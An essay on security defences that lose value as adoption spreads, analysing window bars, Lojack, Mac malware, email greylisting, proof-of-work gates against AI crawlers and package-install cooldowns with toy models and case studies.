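# Defences that lose value as they become universal in AI security

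## What it means for a defence to depend on being uncommon

A firm that builds its products from free software packages sets its tools to wait a week before installing any new release. If a criminal has slipped malicious code into a release, somebody who installed it on the first day will probably have noticed by then, and the package registry will have withdrawn it. Waiting protects the firm partly because other people install new releases sooner.

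That rule, a package cooldown, may be a rarity-dependent defence, meaning a safeguard whose adopters face more risk as its use spreads, other things equal. Economists developed much of the relevant theory for burglary defences such as locks and window bars. It applies equally to computer networks and to AI safeguards, where one filter can apply to millions of users. A safeguard that does well in a trial with few users may do worse once a regulator or an industry standard makes it universal, and the trial alone will not show this.

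### Three quantities and a definition

Let *a*, the adoption share, be the fraction of possible users who have the defence in place, from 0 to 1. Write D(a) for an adopter's risk, meaning the chance that an attack succeeds against a defended user in, say, a year. Write U(a) for the same chance for an undefended user. Total harm, H(a), adds up the losses of everybody. With n users and a loss of L from each successful attack,

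H(a) = n · L · [a · D(a) + (1 − a) · U(a)].

A defence is rarity-dependent if D(a) rises with *a*. The rise need not be steady; D(a) may stay flat until *a* is near its maximum. "Other things equal" means holding fixed whatever would have changed anyway, such as the date and the number of active criminals, but not attackers' response to the adoption, which is part of the effect.

An adopter's protection is best measured here against U(0), the risk people ran before anybody had the defence. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) measures the benefit to protected users in this way. Protection is then U(0) − D(a), where D(a) is an adopter's risk when a fraction *a* of people have the defence. In the strong form of rarity-dependence, protection falls to zero at *a* = 1, so universal adoption leaves everyone with their original risk after paying for the defence. In the weak form,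 protection shrinks but stays positive.

Window bars can take either form. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, distinguishes two benefits of bars that a thief can see from the street. They may send him to another house, and they may slow him down so that he takes less if he does break in. Once every house has bars, households can't expect them to send the thief next door, so any remaining benefit depends on whether the bars reduce his takings. In Shavell's model, a thief increases his effort *e* until its marginal cost equals what he would take from one more house, or s = c′(e). Bars that reduce the takings *s* therefore also reduce his effort, so universal bars lead to fewer break-ins and smaller losses, which is the weak form. If the bars don't change *s*, his effort stays the same and each household faces its original risk.

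Some invented numbers show the shape of the curves. Suppose that burglars make 100 attempts a year among 1,000 houses, each at a different house, and try a barred house only when they run out of unbarred ones. When half the houses have bars, all 100 burglaries happen in the other half. When the share with bars reaches 0.9, the remaining 100 houses are all burgled. Above that share, burglars start trying barred houses too.

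### Defences that gain from wide use

Vaccination works the other way round. A vaccinated person is less likely to catch a disease and so less likely to pass it on, which lowers the risk for everyone else, vaccinated or not. Patching a computer against a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, has the same effect.

Lelarge models this with equations for a random network of users. Only undefended users can be infected directly, and defended users are less likely to catch an infection from an infected neighbour. In one of his examples, users have ten neighbours on average, and undefended users have a 1% chance of direct infection. The chance of catching the infection from each infected neighbour is 50% without the defence and 10% with it. Solving his equations for these values gives the last three rows below.

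| Adoption share | Almost 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars that only divert: adopter's risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Bars that only divert: victims per 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bars that divert and also defeat half of attempts: adopter's risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Bars that divert and also defeat half of attempts: victims per 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Either kind of bars: non-adopter's risk | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% (a lone hold-out) |
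| Protection that stops spread: adopter's risk | 63% | 53% | 29% | 0% |
| Protection that stops spread: non-adopter's risk | 99% | 98% | 82% | 1% (a lone hold-out) |
| Protection that stops spread: victims per 1,000 | 993 | 753 | 345 | 0 |

When everyone has a defence, the incentive to keep it differs from the protection it provides. If bars only divert burglars to other homes, a household that removed its bars would certainly be burgled, so every household keeps them, even though all are as exposed as before anyone installed bars. In the network, a lone hold-out has only a 1% risk of infection and so has little reason to adopt the defence, although universal adoption has saved everyone from near-certain infection. A falling incentive to adopt therefore does not show that a defence depends on being uncommon, because the definition is based on the adopter's own risk.

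Lelarge assumes that attacks strike at random, which favours the favourable result. *Protecting shared information in networks* (De Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) instead lets the attacker pick the least protected target. When a breach at one user seldom exposes another's information, users spend more on security than is good for the group, because each tries not to be the weakest. When users share a lot of information, they spend too little. The same product could therefore harm neighbours in one network and help them in another.

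### Things that look like rarity-dependence

Defences also fail with age. A cipher with a short key weakens as computers get faster, whether one bank uses it or every bank does. Separating the effect of age from the effect of adoption requires comparing places with different adoption shares at the same date, or the same place at two dates between which its share did not change.

A defence that never worked can also seem to lose value as it spreads. While few people use it, its fault is rarely noticed. As adoption grows, failures accumulate and the defence seems to have declined, even though its failure rate was high all along. Early adopters' losses distinguish the two cases. If they really were lower than other people's, the defence had some value then, even if a competent engineer could have broken it in an afternoon.

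Depending on being uncommon is different from depending on a secret design. Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, concerns what attackers know, whereas adoption share concerns how many people use the system. A design can be secret even if a billion phones run it, or published even if only one bank does. The two are still related, because each extra copy of a secret design gives attackers another chance to reverse-engineer it.

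Another case is free-riding, where adopters benefit at other people's expense and suffer nothing for it. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson (2026) accuses users of package cooldowns of treating everyone else as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". This complaint is about fairness, and it could be entirely justified even against a defence that never gets worse for the people who have it. Window bars fit that description up to a share of 0.9.

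### Four mechanisms

Displacement occurs when attackers move from protected victims to unprotected ones, so total harm does not fall. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) shows that when one defender covers a target better than the others do, the attacker moves to the others, they increase their own protection in response, and all of them end up spending too much unless the targets are very valuable. Displacement happens only if attackers can see who has the defence. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, by Ayres and Levitt, examines Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police trace a stolen car. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so it does not steer them towards cars without it, and any fall in theft benefits all owners.

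**Attackers do not bother to break a defence that few people use.** Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. Suppose a share *a* of n potential victims adopts a defence, and breaking it costs C and yields a profit of π from each adopter. The attack is then profitable only when *a* exceeds C / (π · n). Below that threshold, adopters are safe whatever the quality of the defence. The threshold is hard to predict. Rik Farrow, in ;login:'s *Musings* (2012), recalls a calculation from 2008 that Macs would not attract malware writers until they made up 16.6% of client computers. In April 2012, when their share was about 11%, a trojan called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs.

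**The unprotected reveal the threat to the rest.** People who install a release soon after publication may encounter malware first, and the trouble that follows warns those who observe a cooldown, a set wait before installing. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes the general problem: people who act early give others free information, so there can be more waiting than is good for the group. If everyone waits a week and nobody examines the release in the meantime, the malware does its damage a week later. But somebody may well examine it. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a reply from William Woodruff, who advocates cooldowns, that their users depend on security companies with a financial motive to find malware quickly. To the extent that he is right, a cooldown loses little of its value to each user as more people adopt it.

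**The defence works by surprise.** A honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate use, catches an intruder who does not expect one. In Security Boulevard's *Want some more bad news?* (2014), Wendy Nather reports a remark by Jon Ramsey of Dell SecureWorks that the half-life of a security control depends on how pervasive it is. She adds that a compliance rule can end a control's usefulness by making it pervasive. This is a practitioner's observation with no measurement behind it. It implies that a control loses value over time, at a rate that depends on how widely it is adopted.

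### The adaptive attacker

An adaptive attacker knows that a defence is in use and changes method to get round it. Some of the ways a defence loses value as it spreads don't require an adaptive attacker. Displacement requires only that attackers choose among targets, and a cooldown could lose value even against a criminal who did exactly the same thing every time. But a defence that works because few people use it, or because nobody expects it, fails only when somebody makes the effort to adapt.

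In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) models why an attacker would invest in beating a defence. A firm invests in AI-based defence and an attacker in AI-based attack. The attacker's investment makes every attack more potent and the firm's defence less effective. Weakening the defence gains the attacker nothing against an undefended firm, but the gain grows as the firm deploys more defence, so the firm's own spending helps to make research into beating that defence worthwhile. In Bono's view, testing its own systems with the same tools reduces the firm's problem but doesn't remove it, because an attacker can act on a discovery at once, while a defender has to change live systems without breaking them.

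Failure is not inevitable. In some versions of Bono's model, the attacker invests more as the defence grows, then less once the defence is strong enough that further effort isn't worthwhile. The formal result also covers only a single defender. Extending it from one firm with more defence to more firms with the same defence seems reasonable, but Bono argues for his conclusions about many defenders without deriving them.

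In practice, criminals are slow to adapt. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) predicts that, because a new exploit has a high fixed cost, mass attackers will keep using an old one until patching leaves too few vulnerable machines. Allodi and colleagues tested their predictions on two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec and found support for them. They also cite earlier work which found that attackers on the web were using about 100 of some 50,000 known vulnerabilities. This delay can distort measurements of D(a), because a defence that has just become universal may look sound for as long as the old attacks remain profitable elsewhere. The delay applies only to mass attackers. Groups that pursue a few valuable targets will build an attack for a single victim, so an unusual defence gives that victim little protection.

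AI is lowering the fixed cost on which much of this shelter depends. A system in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) spent about eight cents in model fees for each package it exploited. Carlini and colleagues expected this change first in software with few users, because in 2025 language models could not yet match experts at attacking well-guarded systems. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reported thousands of candidate vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which discusses those findings, warns against equating the price of a complete, dependable attack with the cost of running a model. Even so, when the fixed cost C falls, so does the threshold C / (π · n), and adopters of an uncommon defence lose their shelter at a smaller adoption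 share.

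## Defences that send attackers elsewhere or are not yet worth breaking

Take 100 firms and a gang that makes ten attacks a year. A visible defence is on sale. The gang attacks only firms without it, and will return to the same firm if it has to. When *k* firms have the defence, each of the others can expect 10 / (100 − k) attacks a year. (The burglars in the window-bar example never hit a house twice, so bars began to fail there at a share of 0.9. Here adopters stay safe until the last firm joins.)

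| Firms with the defence | 0 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly attacks on each firm without it | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | – |
| Yearly attacks on each firm with it | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Yearly attacks in total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When a defence diverts attacks without preventing any, each purchase gives the remaining firms more reason to buy. Suppose 100 firms suffer ten attacks a year, each costing its victim £1,000, and the defence costs £150 a year. The first buyer would save only £100 a year, so nobody starts. But if an insurer makes 34 firms buy it, each of the other 66 can expect to lose about £152 a year, and buying becomes worthwhile. Each further purchase raises the expected loss for those still without it, until all 100 firms have bought. They then spend £15,000 a year on the defence and still lose £10,000 to attacks. As with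 the window bars, no firm can give up the defence alone without drawing attacks to itself.

A trial comparing protected and unprotected firms would make this defence look excellent, but it would not measure how many attacks the defence prevents. With 50 firms in the trial and 50 outside it, the protected firms would suffer no attacks and the others would suffer ten. That difference in risk is a fair guide to what one more firm gains by joining. To find out how many attacks the defence prevents, the researchers would have to count attacks on everybody before and after it was introduced.

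### When the next target costs more

The gang in the example always finds another victim just as easy and profitable. In practice, attackers may have to settle for harder targets, until the next one isn't worth attacking. Böhme and Moore (2010) built a model of this called the iterated weakest link. One defender owns an asset that can be attacked in *n* ways, each with its own cost to the attacker. In every round, the defender chooses which ways to block, and the attacker then uses the cheapest one left open if it is profitable. The attacker knows the true costs, while the defender has only estimates, and a parameter σ sets the size of their error.

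In their worked case there are 25 possible attacks. The cheapest is expected to cost $15,000, each further one costs $1,000 more, and a successful attack does $25,000 of damage. If the defender knows the costs exactly, the best choice is to block the 11 attacks that cost between $15,000 and $25,000. That pushes the attacker to the twelfth, which would cost $26,000, more than the damage it would do, so no attacks occur even though 14 remain unblocked.

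The best strategy depends on how uncertain the defender is about which links are weak. With a moderate error (σ = 1), a defender who must choose all protection at the start blocks 12 links and is attacked in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who can add protection later starts by blocking nine, then blocks other weak links as attacks reveal them. This defender is attacked in 6.1% of rounds but gets a 52.8% return on security spending, compared with 31.2% for the first. With a large error (σ = 4), the defender who must choose at the start blocks nothing, while the one who can wait still starts by blocking seven.

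Böhme and Moore give the example of payment cards. When British banks replaced signatures with a chip and a PIN, fraud in shops fell, and so did losses from lost and stolen cards used in Britain. Criminals kept cloning British cards but withdrew the money at foreign cash machines that didn't check the chip. Fraud on purchases made without the card present, such as those online, rose much higher than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began giving customers card readers that verify the PIN for online purchases too.

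Chip and PIN kept its value in British shops even when every shop had it, and the fraud moved to channels that lacked it. The banks bore much of the cost of that move, so they had a reason to follow the fraud and close the next channel. In the example of the 100 firms, nobody has that reason, because each firm's losses stop when the gang moves to another firm. Displacement therefore does less lasting damage where one organisation bears the losses of all the targets. Böhme and Moore warn that their model includes only the defender's private costs, and that waiting to be attacked may be bad for the public.

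### Protection that attackers cannot see

Attackers cannot switch to unprotected targets if they cannot tell which targets are protected. Ayres and Levitt studied one such defence, Lojack, a transmitter hidden in a car. Lojack does not stop a thief from taking the car it is in, so any fall in thefts must come from thieves' general fear of picking a car that has it.

A few transmitters might be enough. If 2% of cars had one, to use an invented figure, a thief who stole a single car would have a 2% chance of taking one that the police could follow. A professional who stole 50 a year would have a 64% chance of taking at least one, and the police might follow it to the garage where he keeps the others.

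Lojack reached different parts of the United States in different years, so Ayres and Levitt could compare changes in theft in places with and without it. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, it arrived in Massachusetts in 1986, in South Florida in 1988 and in three more markets in 1990, and by December 1994 it served 12 markets. Car theft fell by 50% in Boston after its introduction, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These before-and-after figures may also reflect other changes in those cities.

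*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* found that car theft also declined, though less, in the rest of each state, so thieves had apparently not just moved out of town. Rates of other crimes barely changed, which suggests that the decline was not part of a general fall in crime and that car thieves did not switch to burglary.

Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more transmitter was as much as 15 times its cost. The buyer received less than a tenth of the total benefit. People therefore buy too few, and Ayres and Levitt thought the insurance discounts offered at the time were much too small. The visible defence in the table has the opposite problem, because everyone ends up buying it and nobody benefits.

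The estimate is for an additional unit when few cars had the device, and it can't be extended to a world where every car has one. Thieves would then have more reason to learn how to find the transmitter and remove it. Hiding a defence keeps it from diverting attackers to other targets, but they still have an incentive to break it once it is common.

### How large a minority can be before attackers come

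For years Macs had little malware, largely because Windows was a bigger market. Many people credited better engineering, but Securelist points out that the Month of Apple Bugs project had revealed many exploitable flaws in the system in 2007, years before criminals took a wide interest in them.

O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when that would end. The calculation is short. Let *s* be the minority platform's share of computers, and let *d* be the share of attacks on the majority platform that its defences stop. Suppose that the minority has no defences, that every computer is worth the same amount *v* to a criminal, and that moving to the other platform costs nothing. Per computer in the whole population, attacking the majority then yields (1 − d)(1 − s)v, and attacking the minority yields sv. The minority becomes the better target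 when

s > (1 − d)(1 − s), which rearranges to s > (1 − d) / (2 − d).

With d = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%, which is O'Donnell's result. The article carried by MacSurfer gives his equation as (1 − 0.8)fv = (1 − f)v, where *f* is the share of computers that are not Macs. The solution is f = 5/6, so the Mac share is one sixth.

| Share of attacks stopped on the majority platform | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.997 |
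|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share at which attackers switch | 50% | 33% | 17% | 9% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

Better protection for Windows users gives attackers more reason to target Macs, which makes Mac users less safe even if the Mac's market share stays the same.

O'Donnell used this to explain why the Flashback trojan had arrived early, at a Mac share of only about 11%. Antivirus programs had improved, he told the author of the article at MacSurfer. In a test of 300,000 samples that March, the worst product detected 93.1% and the best 99.7%. The author put 93% into the equation and got a threshold of 6.5%, which Apple had passed years earlier. (In Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious*, O'Donnell pairs a detection rate of 90% with a share of about 6%. His equation gives 9%.)

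The correction goes too far. At the best product's 99.7%, criminals should have abandoned Windows as soon as Macs reached 0.3% of the market. What the equation leaves out is the fixed cost of changing platforms, as O'Donnell himself acknowledged. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* describes that cost: criminals could buy ready-made Windows malware on the black market, but there was no real market for Mac malware, so anyone who wanted to attack Macs had to build the tools. Adding a one-off cost C to the equation, for a population of N computers, gives

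s > (1 − d + C / (Nv)) / (2 − d).

With d = 0.93, a fixed cost equal to 5% of the computers' combined value would raise the threshold from 6.5% to 11.2%. The new threshold matches the Mac share at the time, but this proves nothing because the 5% is an invented figure. The example does show that a modest fixed cost can matter a lot once the majority is well defended. The cost can also fall suddenly. Computerwoche reports that criminals had begun selling the first construction kit for Mac trojans, which spared buyers most of the work.

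Flashback is an imperfect test of the model. The Mac share is uncertain, since Securelist puts it at a little over 5% worldwide in 2011, less than half the figure used in the American discussion and below even the corrected threshold. Apple had also left the Java flaw that Flashback used unpatched for 48 days after Oracle issued a fix, so slow patching was partly to blame, rather than market share alone. The equation also implies a wholesale switch to Macs, which did not happen. The security firm Kaspersky counted about 250 instances of Mac malware in April 2012, up from almost none in 2003. ;login: reported in the same year that Symantec still collected very little of it, though few Macs ran the software that would have detected any. The model gets the direction right, but its single threshold is too sharp, partly because the first criminals to change platforms take the easiest victims and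 leave less for those who follow.

Rarity protects some targets more than others. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley considers attacks that require effort for each victim. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the criminal needs one success in 20 attempts, he has to find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among the profitable people than among the rest. Without such a trait, most of the profitable people escape attack. Rarity does not protect Mac users in this way, because a web browser normally tells each site which operating system it runs on, and a malicious page can use this to pick out the Macs without extra effort.

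### Greylisting, from 2003 to 2015

In June 2003 Evan Harris proposed greylisting as a way to block spam. A mail server using it checks the address of the machine sending each message, along with the sender and the recipient. If the combination is new, the server refuses the message with a temporary error, which by the rules of email means "try again later". Ordinary mail servers try again, and the message then gets through, but most spam programs of the time just went on to the next address. In *Re*, a reply on the mailing list where Harris announced the idea, Nelson (2003) quotes his claims that greylisting was over 97% effective and "resistant to spammer adaptation".

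Others on the list doubted the second claim at once. Yakov (2003) answered that spammers' failure to retry might change very quickly, and *Spam blocking with greylisting* (2003), on the Linux news site LWN, called the change only a matter of time. In October, jmason.ie's *For Reference* (2003) made the most exact prediction. It argued that anyone who proposes a spam defence must consider what happens if every server administrator adopts it. Greylisting would work until it became reasonably common, and then spam-tool developers would add a retry, which would require storing only about 64 bytes for each address. Spam would get through as before, but legitimate mail would be slower and spam would use twice the bandwidth.

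Nine years later, greylisting still worked. Kucherawy and Crocker (2012) wrote in *Email Greylisting*, the internet standard on the subject, that it "surprisingly remains useful" because, although some spam software got round it, much did not. A mail operator writing at CircleID found in his logs that about two thirds of the machines he greylisted never successfully retried, even though everybody in the business knew about the technique.

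The best measurement comes from Pagani, De Astis and colleagues, in *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*. They collected 11 samples from four malware families that in 2014 sent 93% of spam from botnets (networks of infected computers) and about 70% of all spam worldwide. They ran each sample on a virtual machine and directed its mail to their own server, which made unknown senders wait 5 seconds, 300 seconds or six hours.

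Neither Cutwail, the largest botnet family, nor the two versions of Darkmailer, a smaller one, delivered any messages through greylisting. Together these had sent 56.7% of botnet spam, or about 43% of all spam. Kelihos, with 36.3% of botnet spam, got through. It waited at least 300 seconds before retrying, even when the server would have accepted its mail after five seconds. Since 300 seconds is the usual default in greylisting software, it looks very much as though its developers wrote the retry with greylisting in mind. Even a six-hour delay did not stop Kelihos, which kept retrying until the server accepted its mail.

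So the collapse that people forecast in 2003 happened with one of the two large botnets, and it took up to twelve years. This is partly because spammers, as Kucherawy and Crocker note, care far more about volume than reliability. When a botnet has more addresses than it has time to write to, every retry uses a connection that could have gone to a new address. If a share *a* of servers use greylisting, a new address accepts the message at once with probability 1 − a. A retry succeeds with probability 1 − b, where *b* is the chance that a blacklist has caught the sending machine during the wait. Retrying is therefore worthwhile for such a botnet only when a > b.

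If blacklists catch 40% of the machines during the delay, spammers gain nothing from retrying until greylisting covers more than 40% of servers. Beyond that point they retry, and greylisting loses most of its effect, though the delay still gives blacklists time to stop 40% of the spam. LWN reported that Harris had intended the two to work together. Greylisting is therefore rarity-dependent in the weak form, and the prediction that universal use would erase its benefit did not account for the time the delay gives blacklists.

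This cannot fully explain the behaviour, since the operators of Cutwail and Kelihos faced the same servers and made different choices. Some of the difference is probably because mass attackers are reluctant to rewrite tools that still earn money, as Allodi and colleagues found in attacks on software.

Pagani and colleagues also tested nolisting, in which a domain lists two mail servers, the first of which does not exist. Legitimate senders go on to the second, while a crude spam program gives up. Nolisting stopped only one of the four malware families, Kelihos, even though just 0.52% of domains used it and spammers had little reason to adapt to it. Cutwail went straight to the last server on the list, and Darkmailer followed the rules of email and tried each server in turn. An attacker can thus defeat a rare defence without having heard of it, if he happens to work in a way that the defence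 doesn't catch. Used together, the two methods stopped all four families.

Pagani and colleagues explain that nobody can measure how many servers use greylisting, because an outsider would need a real user's address at each one. The evidence shows how well greylisting worked in various years but not what share of servers used it, so the curve D(a) remains unknown. Greylisting's effects on legitimate mail are easier to measure. On a university server with a 300-second wait, only half of the delayed messages arrived within ten minutes, and some took over 50. Of ten large webmail providers, two stopped retrying before a six-hour wait was over, one of them after half an hour.

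### Proof-of-work gates against AI crawlers

Greylisting makes unknown senders wait. A related idea is to make every visitor do a little computation. Herley explains why this might work against mass attacks, which are profitable only because reaching twice as many people costs hardly any more. Adding a small cost to each attempt makes the total cost grow in proportion to the number of attempts, so an attack with very low returns stops being profitable.

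Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, applies the idea to the crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies. Some of these crawlers had been overloading small sites' servers with requests. Before showing a page, Anubis sends the visitor's browser a puzzle. The browser must find a number that, when combined with a given text and put through a standard scrambling function called a hash, gives a result starting with a certain number of zeros. Finding the number takes many attempts, but the server can check it by running the function once.

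The puzzle takes little computing time. If the result must start with four zeros in hexadecimal notation, the browser needs 16⁴ attempts on average, or 65,536. A processor core that computes a million hashes a second does that in less than a tenth of a second. Suppose that 10,000 sites use the gate and that one solved puzzle admits a crawler to a site for a week. The crawler then needs about 11 minutes of one core's time each week to get into all of them, which is too little to change any AI company's plans.

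At first, many crawlers were kept out because they fetched pages without running the small programs that web pages contain, so they never attempted the puzzle. Greylisting worked in the same way against spammers who didn't retry. This protection lasts only until somebody decides that the protected sites are worth changing the crawler for. Codeberg, a non-profit host for free software projects, reported in August 2025 that AI crawlers had begun solving the puzzles. It said Anubis had until then spared its staff months of maintaining blocklists by hand.

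The collapse came much sooner here than with greylisting, which the attackers' different incentives would explain. A spammer who skips a greylisted address loses one reader among millions, while a crawler that skips a large code host loses material it may not find elsewhere. As more such sites adopt the same gate, one change to the crawler lets it into all of them. Filters shared between AI services have the same problem.

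Requiring more computation would help only a little. If a site required one second of computation for every page, with no weekly pass, a crawl of a billion pages would take about 278,000 hours of processor time, or around $5,600 at two cents an hour. Every human reader would also wait a second for each page, and longer on an old phone. This kind of requirement does keep its effect when everyone adopts it, because the crawler must do the computation again for every page. But a page can be worth far more to the company collecting it than the computation costs, even at the longest delay a reader will put up with.

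## Package cooldowns when everyone waits

A package registry is a public store of reusable code, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python or RubyGems for Ruby. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that anyone can install a release from PyPI or RubyGems seconds after its author publishes it. npm worked the same way until July 2026, when it began to check releases first. Packages use other packages, so a firm may be running code by hundreds of people it has never heard of.

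Bots such as the code host GitHub's Dependabot keep that code up to date. Dependabot checks for new releases on a schedule and proposes each one to a project's developers as a change they can accept. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that 56% of Dependabot schedules are daily and that other software accepts about 8% of Dependabot's proposals without a human decision.

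This speed also helps attackers. In September 2025 an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into revealing login details and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, npm removed the malicious versions after roughly two hours.

An installer with a cooldown reads each release's publication time from the registry and installs the newest release that has reached a set age. It therefore never installs malware that the registry removes before the release reaches that age.

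### From an obscure setting to the default

Renovate, another update bot, added one of the first cooldowns in 2019, mainly because npm lets authors withdraw a release within 72 hours, which could break any program that had already adopted it. Security became the motive in 2025. The JavaScript installers pnpm and Yarn added cooldowns that September, followed by Bun in October and npm's own installer in February 2026. The three main Python installers now have them too, and RubyGems' *Cool down before you install* (2026) announced one for Ruby in June. In October, *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) reported that Rust's installer was about to follow.

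Most of these cooldowns are off by default. Tanaka and colleagues measured adoption among the 10,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, using the 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Dependabot introduced an optional cooldown in July 2025. By the end of April 2026, 135 of the 1,462 repositories (9%) had adopted it, and none had abandoned it.

In 43 of the 135 cases, the trigger was a warning from a linter, a program that checks files for known mistakes. A project can set a general delay and a separate one for each programming language it uses. Of the general delays, 64% were seven days. Tanaka and colleagues observed six increases, all from three or four days to seven, and no decreases.

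In July 2026, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced that a three-day wait, previously opt-in, would apply by default. The adoption share among Dependabot's users must have risen from perhaps a tenth to nearly 1. It is certainly lower among all installs, because a developer who types an install command by hand still gets the newest release unless the installer has its own cooldown.

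### The argument that cooldowns defeat themselves

The objection that universal cooldowns merely postpone the damage rests on three premises:

1. People find malware mainly because early installers run it.
2. Once cooldowns are popular enough, nobody will install early.
3. Attackers will go on publishing the same kind of malware.

If attackers do change their methods, the outcome could be better or worse than a mere delay, depending on what they change to.

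### LiteLLM and Axios

Two attacks in March 2026 are relevant to the first premise. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use AI models from many companies. On 24 March, attackers published versions that copied passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets from the computers that installed them. An engineer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, unintentionally installed one because a code editor plugin depended on LiteLLM. The malware ran whenever Python started, and each copy started Python again, so copies multiplied until the computer crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) attributes the crash to a bug in the malware. The company was the first to report the release to PyPI.

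According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. By then the malicious versions had been downloaded over 119,000 times, and 13 users had reported them. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installs at the time took whatever version was newest, so there were still very many early installers.

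Axios is a JavaScript package for making web requests, with about 100 million downloads a week. A week after the LiteLLM attack, somebody hijacked it and made it depend on a malicious package called plain-crypto-js. Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026) reports that the attacker published the malicious version of plain-crypto-js at 23:59:12 UTC on 30 March, and that Socket's automated scanner flagged it at 00:05:41, about six and a half minutes later, without needing a victim to notice anything first.

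Until the registry removes a malicious release, a scanning company's alert helps mainly its own customers. According to Datadog Security Labs, the malicious Axios releases were discovered about three hours after they came out. One Axios collaborator could not shut the attacker out because the hijacked account had more permissions than the collaborator's own.

Scanners have caught a good deal of malware without relying on complaints. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a 37-day trial of a detector on 91,949 PyPI packages. Each day, the detector found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms, few enough for one person to check.

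Scanners also miss a lot of malware. The new detector in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found 219 malicious packages that were still on PyPI, with 39,420 downloads in three months. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole cloud credentials from March 2021 until somebody discovered it in November 2024, after 37,100 downloads. Mirrors and other machines probably made some of those downloads, but early installers failed to raise the alarm too. The first premise is therefore too simple, because scanners can find malware that has hurt nobody and people can install malware for years without noticing it.

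### A toy model of discovery

How much early installers matter depends on how fast scanners work without them. Suppose that scanners find a malicious release at a rate of h_s per day, and that early installers would find it at a rate of h_u per day if nobody used a cooldown. Treat discovery and removal as one event. At adoption share *a*, only 1 − a of users install early, so their rate falls to h_u(1 − a). The chance that the release is still undiscovered after *c* days is

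exp(−(h_s + h_u(1 − a)) · c).

Someone who updates as soon as the cooldown ends faces exactly this risk from each malicious release. The rates in the table are invented. With h_s = 0.5, scanners alone take two days on average to detect a malicious release, and with h_u = 2, early installers alone take half a day. The table also assumes that early installers install every release immediately and that the malware infects all of them.

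| Adoption share | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter's risk, three-day cooldown | 0.06% | 1.1% | 12% | 22% |
| Adopter's risk, seven-day cooldown | under 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Adopter's risk, three days, no scanners (h_s = 0) | 0.25% | 5% | 55% | 100% |
| Victims per 1,000 users, three-day cooldown | 1,000 | 506 | 210 | 223 |
| Victims per 1,000 users, seven-day cooldown | 1,000 | 500 | 107 | 30 |
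| Victims per 1,000 users, three days, no scanners | 1,000 | 525 | 594 | 1,000 |

On these figures, a cooldown is rarity-dependent in the weak form. When everyone waits three days, each adopter's risk of infection rises from 0.06% to 22%, which is still far better than certain infection. Without scanners, the cooldown is rarity-dependent in the strong form, and a universal cooldown of any length protects nobody by this route.

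With scanners and a three-day cooldown, the number of victims is lowest, at 206 per 1,000, when about 93% of users wait. Beyond that share, when another person stops installing early, the lost warning does more harm than their waiting prevents. The effect disappears with a seven-day cooldown, because scanners then have time to make most of the detections.

A longer wait can make up for the missing early installers. A universal cooldown would have to last 15 days to give everyone the 0.06% risk that a lone adopter gets by waiting three days.

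Real discovery rates vary widely. PyPI and npm dealt with the malicious releases of LiteLLM and Axios within hours, much faster than in the model, while the credential-stealing malware in *CHASE* lasted more than three years. Assuming a single constant rate therefore overstates the benefit of long waits. If 20% of malicious releases survive for a week, a constant rate implies that 4% survive for two. But if that 20% is malware that no current scanner recognises, nearly all of it will survive the second week as well.

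### Who still goes first

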